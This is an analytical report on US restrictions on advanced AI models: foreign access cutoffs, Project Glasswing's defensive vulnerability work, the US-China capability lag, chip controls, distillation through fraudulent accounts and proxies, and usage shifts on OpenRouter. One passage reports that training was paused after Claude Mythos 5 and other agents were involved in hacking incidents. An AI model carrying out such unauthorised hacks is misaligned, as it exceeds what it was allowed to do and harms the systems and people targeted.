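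Macron also warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them, National Law Review reported. He promised more money for France's own AI industry to guard against a cutoff. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who attended as a guest, shared the concern and wanted democracies to have unrestricted access to advanced models so that they could protect critical infrastructure.

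G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to let allies use the restricted models for cyber defence. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that the partners could be countries or companies. Macron expected progress within weeks, but the summit ended without an agreement, and US officials turned down a request for a bilateral exemption, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. Access has since returned mostly through the approval of individual organisations. A French hospital can use the models if it is approved, but this gives the French government no general right to them.

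Glasswing's foreign partners had the most immediate reason to complain. On 2 June, Anthropic had announced it was opening Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. Among them were power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA were also getting access. The organisations had to pass security checks first, so some may have had little or no time with a Mythos model before the order arrived ten days after the announcement.

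Foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the export controls ended. In October Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access without a new review, but only for the models they already used. It says it is still working with the government to make more organisations in the United States and abroad eligible.

### Contracts and procurement

Lawyers have told customers to prepare for another shutdown. HSF Kramer advises companies to review their supplier contracts and plan for the sudden loss of an essential model. Greenberg Traurig recommends recording when access stopped and which model, if any, replaced the suspended one. It also warns that a replacement may break a company's promises to its own customers, such as promises about how their data is handled. A hospital, for example, could name an acceptable substitute in its software contract and require the supplier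 to report any switch.

National Law Review argues that the legal restrictions on a model may now matter to buyers as much as what it can do. It adds that using software that supports several models does not solve the problem by itself, because American and Chinese models carry different legal risks. This advice comes from lawyers, who benefit when clients worry about contracts, and it does not show how many buyers have changed their contracts. Legion LegalTech's short-lived lawsuit is firmer evidence that the June shutdown harmed at least one customer.

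Approved users have had to accept new conditions too. Anthropic normally keeps records of their use to check for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require login methods that resist phishing. A large bank can probably meet this requirement easily, but a small hospital may find it harder.

### Did defenders get a head start?

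Restricted access is meant to give defenders time to fix flaws. Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. The partners and Anthropic have rated more than 33,000 of these as critical or high severity.

Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher because only some of the partners supplied data, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. However, the existing total comes from 33 reports by organisations that classified their findings differently, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). It also does not show how many of the flaws the partners would have found with weaker models.

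More importantly, defenders have only found these flaws. Each one still needs a repair, which every affected organisation must then install. Two days after publishing the figures, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet brought "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It started offering free scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* had also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

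The benefits can reach people who never use the model. If Microsoft finds and repairs a flaw in Windows, a hospital is safer once it installs the update. But confidentiality agreements at first made it harder for partners to warn others. After a member of Congress asked Anthropic to reconsider the agreements, the company said in May that partners could share their findings outside the programme, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats*.

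Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share information about threats, has argued for widening access slowly. It pointed to Cobalt Strike, a program built in 2012 to help defenders simulate attacks. Criminals used it against hospitals and others, and a joint effort to stop them made little progress until 2023. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic can close a Mythos account, whereas nobody can recall copies of a program from criminals. But an attacker who gets into an approved account could do damage before Anthropic notices, and by May there were unconfirmed claims that outsiders had used Mythos.

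Health-ISAC also expected tools like Mythos to spread worldwide by late 2026, which would give defenders only months to prepare. The June order used up some of that time. American organisations lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and many foreign partners lost it for longer, although they had been given it to find flaws in their systems before attackers did.

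## Do the restrictions slow the development of capable models?

The restrictions probably slow Chinese developers somewhat, but the evidence does not show by how much. On most estimates, Chinese models trail the best public American ones by about four to eight months. Chip controls may contribute to that gap by leaving Chinese companies with less compute, and developers' bans may add to it by making it harder for those companies to use the strongest American models in research or copy them through distillation. American developers can also slow themselves down, but one forecasting group estimates that Anthropic's latest training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

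### How far behind are Chinese models?

On 1 May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from exam design that treats each model as a student and each task as a question. The method uses the models' right and wrong answers to estimate each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

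CAISI scores models on a scale where 200 more points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI expressed the gap in months by plotting each country's leading models by release date, fitting a line to each group and comparing the lines.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. Its V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5.5 on well-known tests, such as a set of graduate-level science questions (90% against 96%). But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. The unpublished test is better evidence because developers can tune a model to public tests, and the answers may leak into its training data. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results.

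The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it lagged by six months overall but only four in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tested both Chinese models on cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that they trailed closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

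| Chinese model | Test | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated attack on a company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

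Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the best American models. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, while the best American models did so about 20 times. In AISI's simulated network attack, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten tries. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that on another set of long hacking tasks, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero as recently as the end of 2025.

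K3's other results varied widely. People comparing web pages written by different models preferred K3's to Claude Fable 5's, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, K3 scored about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%. Taking these mixed results into account, thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four months behind.

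The latest Chinese contender, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows how much an estimate depends on its date. When Moonshot launched the model in October, it scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of ten evaluations (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in November. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the same index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026), which is a large gap for a model with a score of 55 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

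EconoTimes also reported that K3.1 Pro took only 93 days to match a closed American model on a different index. Its lag behind the frontier could be longer if the American model was not the best available when that model was released.

Outside testers do not examine every important Chinese model promptly. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The official cites the joint assessment of K3 as proof that governments can publish within days.

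### Turning a score into months

The research group Epoch AI has the longest series of comparisons. It combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also measures the gap between open-weight and closed models, which is not quite the same comparison, although many of the strongest open models are Chinese. It finds that the best open models have been an average of four months and eight points behind since January 2026.

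The eight-point and four-month figures are hard to reconcile. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points should take about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). Epoch compares the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. Eight points would equal four months only if the frontier were advancing by 24 points a year.

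The mismatch arises mainly because developers release models at intervals, so the frontier rises in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 in January, a new one scores 158 in April, and an open model scores 151 in May. The open model has passed January's best model, which suggests a lag of about four months. But it is seven points below the current best, which suggests a lag of six months if the frontier rises 14 points a year.

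A third method, comparing the open model with the next one above it, from April, would give a lag of only one month. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, scaling01 explains that using the nearest model above will underestimate the lag and using the nearest one below will overestimate it. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line to each group and measure the distance between the lines, as CAISI does. This is less sensitive to the timing of any one release, but it can be slow to show a sudden change.

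When progress speeds up, a developer that stays six months behind falls further behind in what its models can do. thezvi made this point about K3, writing that the gap was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now".

### Models the public cannot see

All these estimates depend on when companies release their models rather than when they finish them. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, by Amodei's account, though it gave selected partners a preview in April. If a Chinese company matches that preview in December 2026, the lag will be ten months measured from February, eight from the April preview, and six from June, when the public first got a Mythos-class model.

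thezvi raised the same problem with GLM-5.2. In thezvi's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger accepts that one can call the model four to seven months behind, but only by using public release dates and leaving out the Mythos class altogether.

Government testers can partly correct for this, because companies sometimes give them restricted models. CAISI included one, Mythos Preview, in its report on GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench. Claude Opus 4.8, which was already on public sale, scored 61%, and Mythos Preview scored 80%, so GLM-5.2 was much further behind the restricted model than the public one.

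Nobody outside the companies can do the same for models that remain internal. According to the satirical post *We Did Warn You*, by therandomarchivist, Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic both had substantially more powerful models than they sold. On the podcast ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. If so, it would also be hard to tell whether companies had slowed down.

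A developer's caution can make China appear to catch up. If Anthropic finishes a model in January and releases it in April, the gap between released models will be up to three months smaller than if it had released immediately, even though no Chinese company has worked any faster. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but Moonshot at least publishes quickly. It planned to release K3's weights within 11 days of launch and K3.1 Pro's within 12.

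### Less compute for rivals

Chip controls can slow a developer at several stages. It may have to train a smaller model or train the same model for longer. Its researchers can run fewer experiments, which makes it harder to find better methods. Chips used to serve customers are also unavailable for research.

Chinese developers have said they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demand used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

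Executives have reasons to blame chips, since doing so excuses a weaker model and adds to the pressure to lift the controls. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model is more convincing because it concerns one particular weakness. The company wrote that V3.2 had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more.

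K3 gives some support to the same explanation. thezvi judged it closer to American models in post-training than in pretraining. Pretraining usually takes far more compute than post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools, so a shortage of chips would produce that pattern. Distillation would too, because it mostly helps with post-training. American companies may also be better at pretraining.

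The controls did not stop Moonshot from training a very large model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and thezvi thinks its size explains many of its gains. If so, Moonshot got closer to the frontier largely by using more compute, which suggests that compute matters a great deal and that the company could get enough of it. thezvi did not expect Moonshot to be able to make another such jump in size soon. K3.1 Pro fits that expectation, because Moonshot made it by giving K3 more post-training.

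Nobody can observe how much compute Chinese companies would have had without the controls, or how much better that compute would have made their models, so the controls' effect is hard to estimate. Epoch's series begins in 2023, a few months after the first broad chip rule, so it can't be used to compare the periods before and after the controls. American policy has also changed repeatedly since then, and Chinese companies have used chips they stockpiled, smuggled or rented abroad.

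The gap in months is a poor guide to the gap in chips, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose leading developers quadruple their training compute every year, and that nothing else affects a model's ability. A rival seven months behind would then be using a little less than half as much compute as the leaders. If it has only a tenth as much, compute alone would put it about 20 months behind, so something else must be making up the difference, perhaps more efficient methods, published research or distillation. The controls could therefore be putting Chinese developers much more than seven months behind in compute, even though their models trail by only seven months.

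A small gap does not prove that chips are unimportant, because a developer that is good at saving compute would presumably get even more from a larger supply. But critics can reply that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to become efficient, and that the controls have therefore weakened their own effect over time. Both arguments are plausible, and we cannot tell from the size of the gap which is right.

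### Less access to strong models

Developers now use their own models to help build the next ones, so a company without access to a strong model may do research more slowly. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI, so this disadvantage could be considerable.

Regional bans deny Chinese developers only part of that help. Anthropic has admitted that some restricted companies still access Claude, and ChinaTalk discussed Chinese users who do so through proxy services, which relay their requests from elsewhere. Chinese companies can also use each other's models to write code. The limits on Mythos-class models are probably harder to get around, because Anthropic approves each organisation. But they also shut out most American companies, so they protect Anthropic's lead more than America's.

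Another problem is distillation, in which a rival sends a strong model many prompts, often coding problems or tasks that require several tools, and trains its own model on the solutions. The rival still needs a capable model and plenty of compute, but it can skip much of the trial and error that the original developer paid for.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of doing this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the same month.

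Those numbers show that regional bans leak, but they don't measure how much the exchanges improved anyone's model. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Yet two months later DeepSeek had the best Chinese model CAISI had tested. Either a small number of well-chosen exchanges can help a great deal, or DeepSeek's progress came mostly from its own work. Anthropic could see what the accounts asked for, but not what the companies did with the answers. It also had an interest in making the accusation, because it sells a competing product and supports stricter chip controls.

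The evidence on K3 is also incomplete. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a White House adviser's accusation that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model. thezvi agrees that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly helps explain K3, but calls it "nothing close to the whole story".

Moonshot had little time to copy much from Fable 5. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Distillation can come late in training, so Moonshot may have worked quickly, but it may also have relied on older versions of Claude. The June order could have interrupted the copying, though nobody has shown that it did.

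Safeguard classifiers may limit distillation more reliably than bans do. A company that gets around Anthropic's regional rules still reaches only the public version of Fable 5, which refuses to write attack code, so the company can copy how the model builds a website but not how it takes over a browser. That would fit K3's success at web design and its failure to gain full control in the browser tests. But K3 also did badly on the hardest mathematics, which no classifier blocks, so weak underlying ability must explain at least some of the gap. Moonshot also deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's cybersecurity abilities in training, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Čínské překvapení*.

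The bans have had no obvious effect on the overall trend. According to thezvi, the preliminary score of Moonshot's K3 on Epoch's index was exactly on the trend set by earlier Chinese models. Anthropic had tightened its ownership rule ten months earlier. If the rule had seriously hampered Moonshot, K3 might have scored below the trend, unless greater size or better methods compensated.

### What Anthropic's delay achieves

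A training delay affects the frontier as well as the distance between the leader and its rivals. Amodei wants a delay so that safety work has time to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that capabilities had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

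The delays so far are much shorter. Anthropic announced a six-week delay in November. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after Claude Mythos 5 and other models were involved in security incidents.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated how long the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of two to three days. The group thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the postponement.

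The model tracks a leading company's "effective compute", which is its training compute adjusted for improvements in its methods. AI reaches milestones such as automating programming when effective compute is high enough. As AI gets better at research, it helps methods improve faster, so the next milestone comes sooner.

This helps explain why the estimated delay is a few days rather than six weeks. Anthropic has postponed one large training run, but its smaller experiments continue, so its methods keep improving. When the run starts in January, it should produce a better model than the same run would have produced in November. The estimate is that this improvement makes up for about 94% of the 42 days. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei accepts that continuing research will offset some of the delay, but by no means all of it.

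The true effect may be somewhat larger. A new pretraining run can produce a sudden improvement that smaller experiments do not, and later research may depend on the resulting model. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Their absence could slow capability research for longer than the training delay.

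The effect on the industry could equally be smaller, or zero. If OpenAI reaches a dangerous capability before Anthropic would have, Anthropic's delay does not postpone that capability's arrival. therandomarchivist cites an October Washington Post report that there was little evidence earlier calls for restraint had slowed the industry as a whole.

Any such forecast is also very uncertain. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, warns that when progress is accelerating, small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the predicted dates. An estimate in days therefore sounds more precise than this kind of model can be. But the model's main conclusion, that delaying one run matters much less than slowing the research around it, does not depend on the exact number.

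The project's estimates for waiting periods like Anthropic's 14 days support that conclusion:

| Measure | Assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | The company keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid automation | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated; about 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
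| 60- to 90-day waiting period | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated; 3.5–5 months until nearly all white-collar work is |

A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each new model. Anthropic has promised the 14-day version only as an experiment. Amodei has proposed the longer one as legislation. Lifland calls the assumptions behind that estimate generous.

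A short delay to capabilities can still be worthwhile if the company uses the time well. A hundred people spending six weeks on security may find problems they would otherwise have missed, even if the next model arrives almost on schedule. The AI Futures estimate measures only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed, so it does not include any improvement in their safety when they arrive.

### Controls that buy time to slow down

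Critics of self-imposed delay worry that China will use the time to catch up. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown for that reason, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. A six-week delay that set Anthropic back the full six weeks would use up about a fifth of the lead if China is seven months behind, but little more than 1% if the AI Futures estimate is right.

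Amodei sees chip controls as a way to protect the lead while American companies take more care. According to thezvi, he backed three bills on chips in his November essay and argued that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Thezvi thinks the lead is even larger. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want to extend the American lead, partly to gain time to manage risks and strengthen the US position in negotiations. Unlike Amodei, they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks.

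Lifland doubts that the United States could keep a long enough lead. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the gap with China, and would probably require an international agreement. On this view, chip controls could not provide enough time by themselves, but they could still be useful as a bargaining tool or as a fallback if negotiations fail.

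### How quickly a withheld ability becomes cheap

Even a restriction that works may keep an ability scarce only briefly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today will cost about $28 in six months, less than $8 in a year and 59 cents in two years.

The cost of some abilities has fallen much faster than average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen at most 47-fold.

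AISI found a similar difference in hacking. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro ($0.28), which was released five months later. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, which may not reflect what the computing costs. The comparison also leaves out tasks that V4 Pro could not do reliably.

When a developer withholds an ability, falling prices can spread it only after someone else builds a model that has it and agrees to sell or publish that model. The measured gaps suggest that this takes a few months for many abilities, and longer for the hardest kinds of hacking and mathematics. The ability can then become affordable to small companies and criminals within a year or so. AISI therefore describes the gap as preparation time for defenders.

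Chip controls also become less effective if falling prices reflect real savings in compute, because a Chinese company with the same chips as last year can then answer many times more questions at last year's level of ability. The controls would then do little to keep existing abilities from China. They have a better chance of delaying new ones, because developers at the frontier keep using more compute.

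### One gap, opposite conclusions

Supporters of restrictions can point out that no Chinese model has ever led Epoch's index, despite China's many skilled researchers, its access to published American methods and at least some distillation. They infer that a chip shortage is holding Chinese developers back and that the gap would close without the controls. Critics note that the lag has remained a matter of months through four years of chip rules, and that it has recently narrowed in cybersecurity. Hospodářské noviny concluded from K3.1 Pro that even dramatic limits on access to the best American models had not helped the American companies.

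Neither side can observe what would have happened without the restrictions. American companies started with more money, more chips and several years' experience, so they might be seven months ahead even if the United States had never restricted chip exports. Or Chinese companies might have overtaken them by now. A stable gap could mean that the controls have no effect, or that they offset a strong Chinese advantage in some other area.

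Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 could provide a better test. If many of the chips reach Chinese developers and their models then improve most in pretraining, while distillation and American release schedules stay much the same, that would be good evidence that the chip shortage had slowed those developers. If the extra chips made little difference, the critics would have a much stronger case.

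## Do the restrictions move development and demand elsewhere?

The restrictions have moved some activity, though less than the most quoted figures suggest. Activity can move in four ways: users switch to other models, Chinese companies move their computing to third countries, rivals build their own chips and models, or developers and researchers leave. Chip controls have clearly pushed some Chinese computing into South-East Asia and given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Many users have switched to Chinese models, but that shift began before the June order, and price is a simpler explanation for it. There is little sign that developers are leaving the United States.

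### Have users switched?

Most claims about users rely on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach many companies' models through one API. Chinese models handled roughly 61% of its tokens in mid-2026, according to National Law Review. The same percentage had been circulating since February, but as a share of only the ten most popular models. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* reported that Chinese models processed 5.3 trillion of the top ten's 8.7 trillion tokens in one week. The whole platform processed 12.1 trillion, so the Chinese models in the top ten had about 44% of the total.

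By the summer, the broader claim was about right. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* analysed a year of OpenRouter data and found that Chinese models had nearly two-thirds of usage in July. The combined share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72% to 33% in the year to June (宋, 2026, *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*).

American companies also use Chinese models. In one week in July, these models accounted for 57% of the tokens that US firms used on OpenRouter, according to *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, halved its AI spending by steering employees towards Kimi and GLM models, and DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler coding work.

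The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June is a rough test of whether restrictions caused the shift. The table shows weekly figures from 宋 in trillions of tokens. The national totals count only models in OpenRouter's weekly top nine.

| Week in June 2026 | Whole platform | Chinese models in the top nine | US models in the top nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 36.1 | 14.19 | 3.20 |
| 8–14 (order on the 12th) | 44.6 | 18.42 | 5.72 |
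| 15–21 | 46.7 | 18.81 | 5.76 |
| 22–28 | 46.7 | 20.39 | 4.25 |

Use of Chinese models had grown by 27% and 30% in the two weeks up to 14 June. 宋 reported that it grew by only 2% in the first full week of the shutdown, when use of American models also rose slightly. The following week, use of Chinese models rose 8% and use of American models fell 26%. This could reflect users switching, but the whole fall could also be due to Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropping out of the top nine, which removed its tokens from the American total. That total fell by 1.51 trillion tokens, and Sonnet 4.6 had ranked just behind a model with 1.69 trillion. Z.ai had also just released GLM-5.2, which attracted users of its own.

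Chinese models had in any case led on almost every day since about 19 March, by JDN's count, nearly three months before the order.

The test is weak because there was little demand to displace. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available, as TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* pointed out. Hospitals and ministries that lost confidence in American suppliers would also take months to change their plans, and many would not buy through OpenRouter.

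Chinese developers tried to benefit from Anthropic's troubles. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model nobody could withdraw, and its shares rose by more than 30% in a day, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Investors were reacting to both the new model and Anthropic's troubles, so the rise doesn't show how much each contributed. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected companies and governments to explore Chinese open models and those of Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Mistral had not gained much on OpenRouter by the summer, with 0.6% of the year's volume according to JDN.

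### What the traffic figures leave out

OpenRouter's figures omit developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* acknowledges. The figures probably understate American use in particular. OpenAI has never led the platform, and JDN suspects that most of OpenAI's customers go to the company directly.

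The top-nine totals can also mislead because they leave out usage of every model below ninth place. In late July, weekly usage of the Chinese models on the list was 14 times that of the American ones, according to 聯合新聞網's *前九榜單剩輝達一家美廠！陸大模型周調用量達美國14倍 連13周超美*. Two Claude models had just fallen off the list, leaving a free Nvidia model as the only American entry, but that doesn't necessarily mean their users had switched to other models.

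The platform processed 7.18 trillion tokens in a week in November 2025 and 210 trillion in a week a year later, about 29 times as many. In that later week, the three American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion tokens, more than twice the whole platform's volume a year before. American developers' share fell while their usage grew, so the lower share doesn't mean they lost customers.

Anthropic accounted for about 12% of the tokens used on OpenRouter but roughly half of the money spent there, according to Fortune (2026). Customers therefore paid about seven times as much per token, on average, for Anthropic's models as for everyone else's. They seem to use cheap models for bulk work and expensive ones where quality matters.

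Ramp, a company that manages business spending, has data on a wider range of purchases. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1% of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid for platforms that serve open models in July, up from 4.5% in January. In July, 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI, and both shares were rising. But these customers are mostly American businesses and the June order was aimed at foreigners, so comparable data for Indian or Brazilian companies would be a much better test of whether the order moved demand.

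### Price, openness or access?

Price is the strongest rival explanation for demand moving elsewhere. In July, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company that generates a billion tokens a month would pay $50,000 for Fable and $870 for DeepSeek, so it would have a reason to choose DeepSeek even if it had no concerns about export law.

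An analyst quoted in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, offers a counterexample. DeepSeek raised the prices of its flagship models in mid-August, and its traffic was still growing rapidly in October. But most of that traffic came from V4.1 Flash, a lighter model, so customers may have avoided the more expensive ones.

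Apart from any price advantage, a company can download an open-weight model, adapt it and keep its data in-house. Thomson Reuters built a document-review model on Alibaba's Qwen for work it had previously used Claude for. Harvey, a legal technology company that OpenAI has backed, built a model on Kimi K3.

According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads and American models had 723 million. By February 2026, Chinese models were also the basis for 70% of new derivative models, which are versions adapted by other people.

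These counts are weak evidence about frontier models. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, whereas K3 has 2.8 trillion. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, because automated software can download the same file many times and a bank that downloads a model once for 50,000 employees counts as one. Qwen alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the Chinese total.

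Developers' own limits probably contributed more to this shift than export law did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their best models, so anyone who wants their own copy of a strong model has to look elsewhere. There is demand for American open models when companies release them. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had exceptionally high downloads for models of their size.

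Restrictions based on location may affect which models scientists use. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles to see which models researchers used. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China, after adjusting for field and date. Chinese scientists can't officially use ChatGPT or Claude, which would help explain the difference.

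It can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's Llama was also free to download, and Chinese institutions used non-Chinese open models slightly less than others did (15.0% versus 18.5%). Language, familiarity and local support presumably matter too. The study shows who uses which models, but it doesn't track whether individual researchers switched from one to another.

An American startup can switch to a Chinese model without moving its computing to China. Many use copies run by hosting companies so that the data stay in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). If a startup in Chicago drops Claude for DeepSeek, Anthropic loses the sale, but the startup may still rent Nvidia chips in Virginia from an American cloud company.

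### Computing in third countries

The evidence for relocation is much more direct for compute. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, had almost no data centres in 2019. Five years later, the research firm DC Byte counted about 1.6 gigawatts of capacity there, including projects still planned or under construction. Companies have also built large sites in Indonesia and Thailand.

Chip controls explain only part of the data-centre boom in Johor. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and electricity, and Johor had both. Microsoft, Google and other American companies have also built in the region for their own customers. The growth in capacity therefore doesn't reliably show how much Chinese computing has moved there.

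Individual cases are better evidence. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 4.8 petabytes of training data. Their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and they planned to take the trained model home. If each server held eight H100s, the cluster had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 38 million, three times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

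The newspaper later reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. At B200 speeds, those chips would provide about seven times the threshold. An Indonesian telecommunications company had bought the servers for around $100 million. Neither arrangement required breaking export law, since the rules generally didn't cover renting. In both cases, Chinese developers went abroad because they could not buy the same chips at home.

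Smuggling brings the chips to China instead. Several criminal cases give a sense of the scale:

- In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million, which had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.
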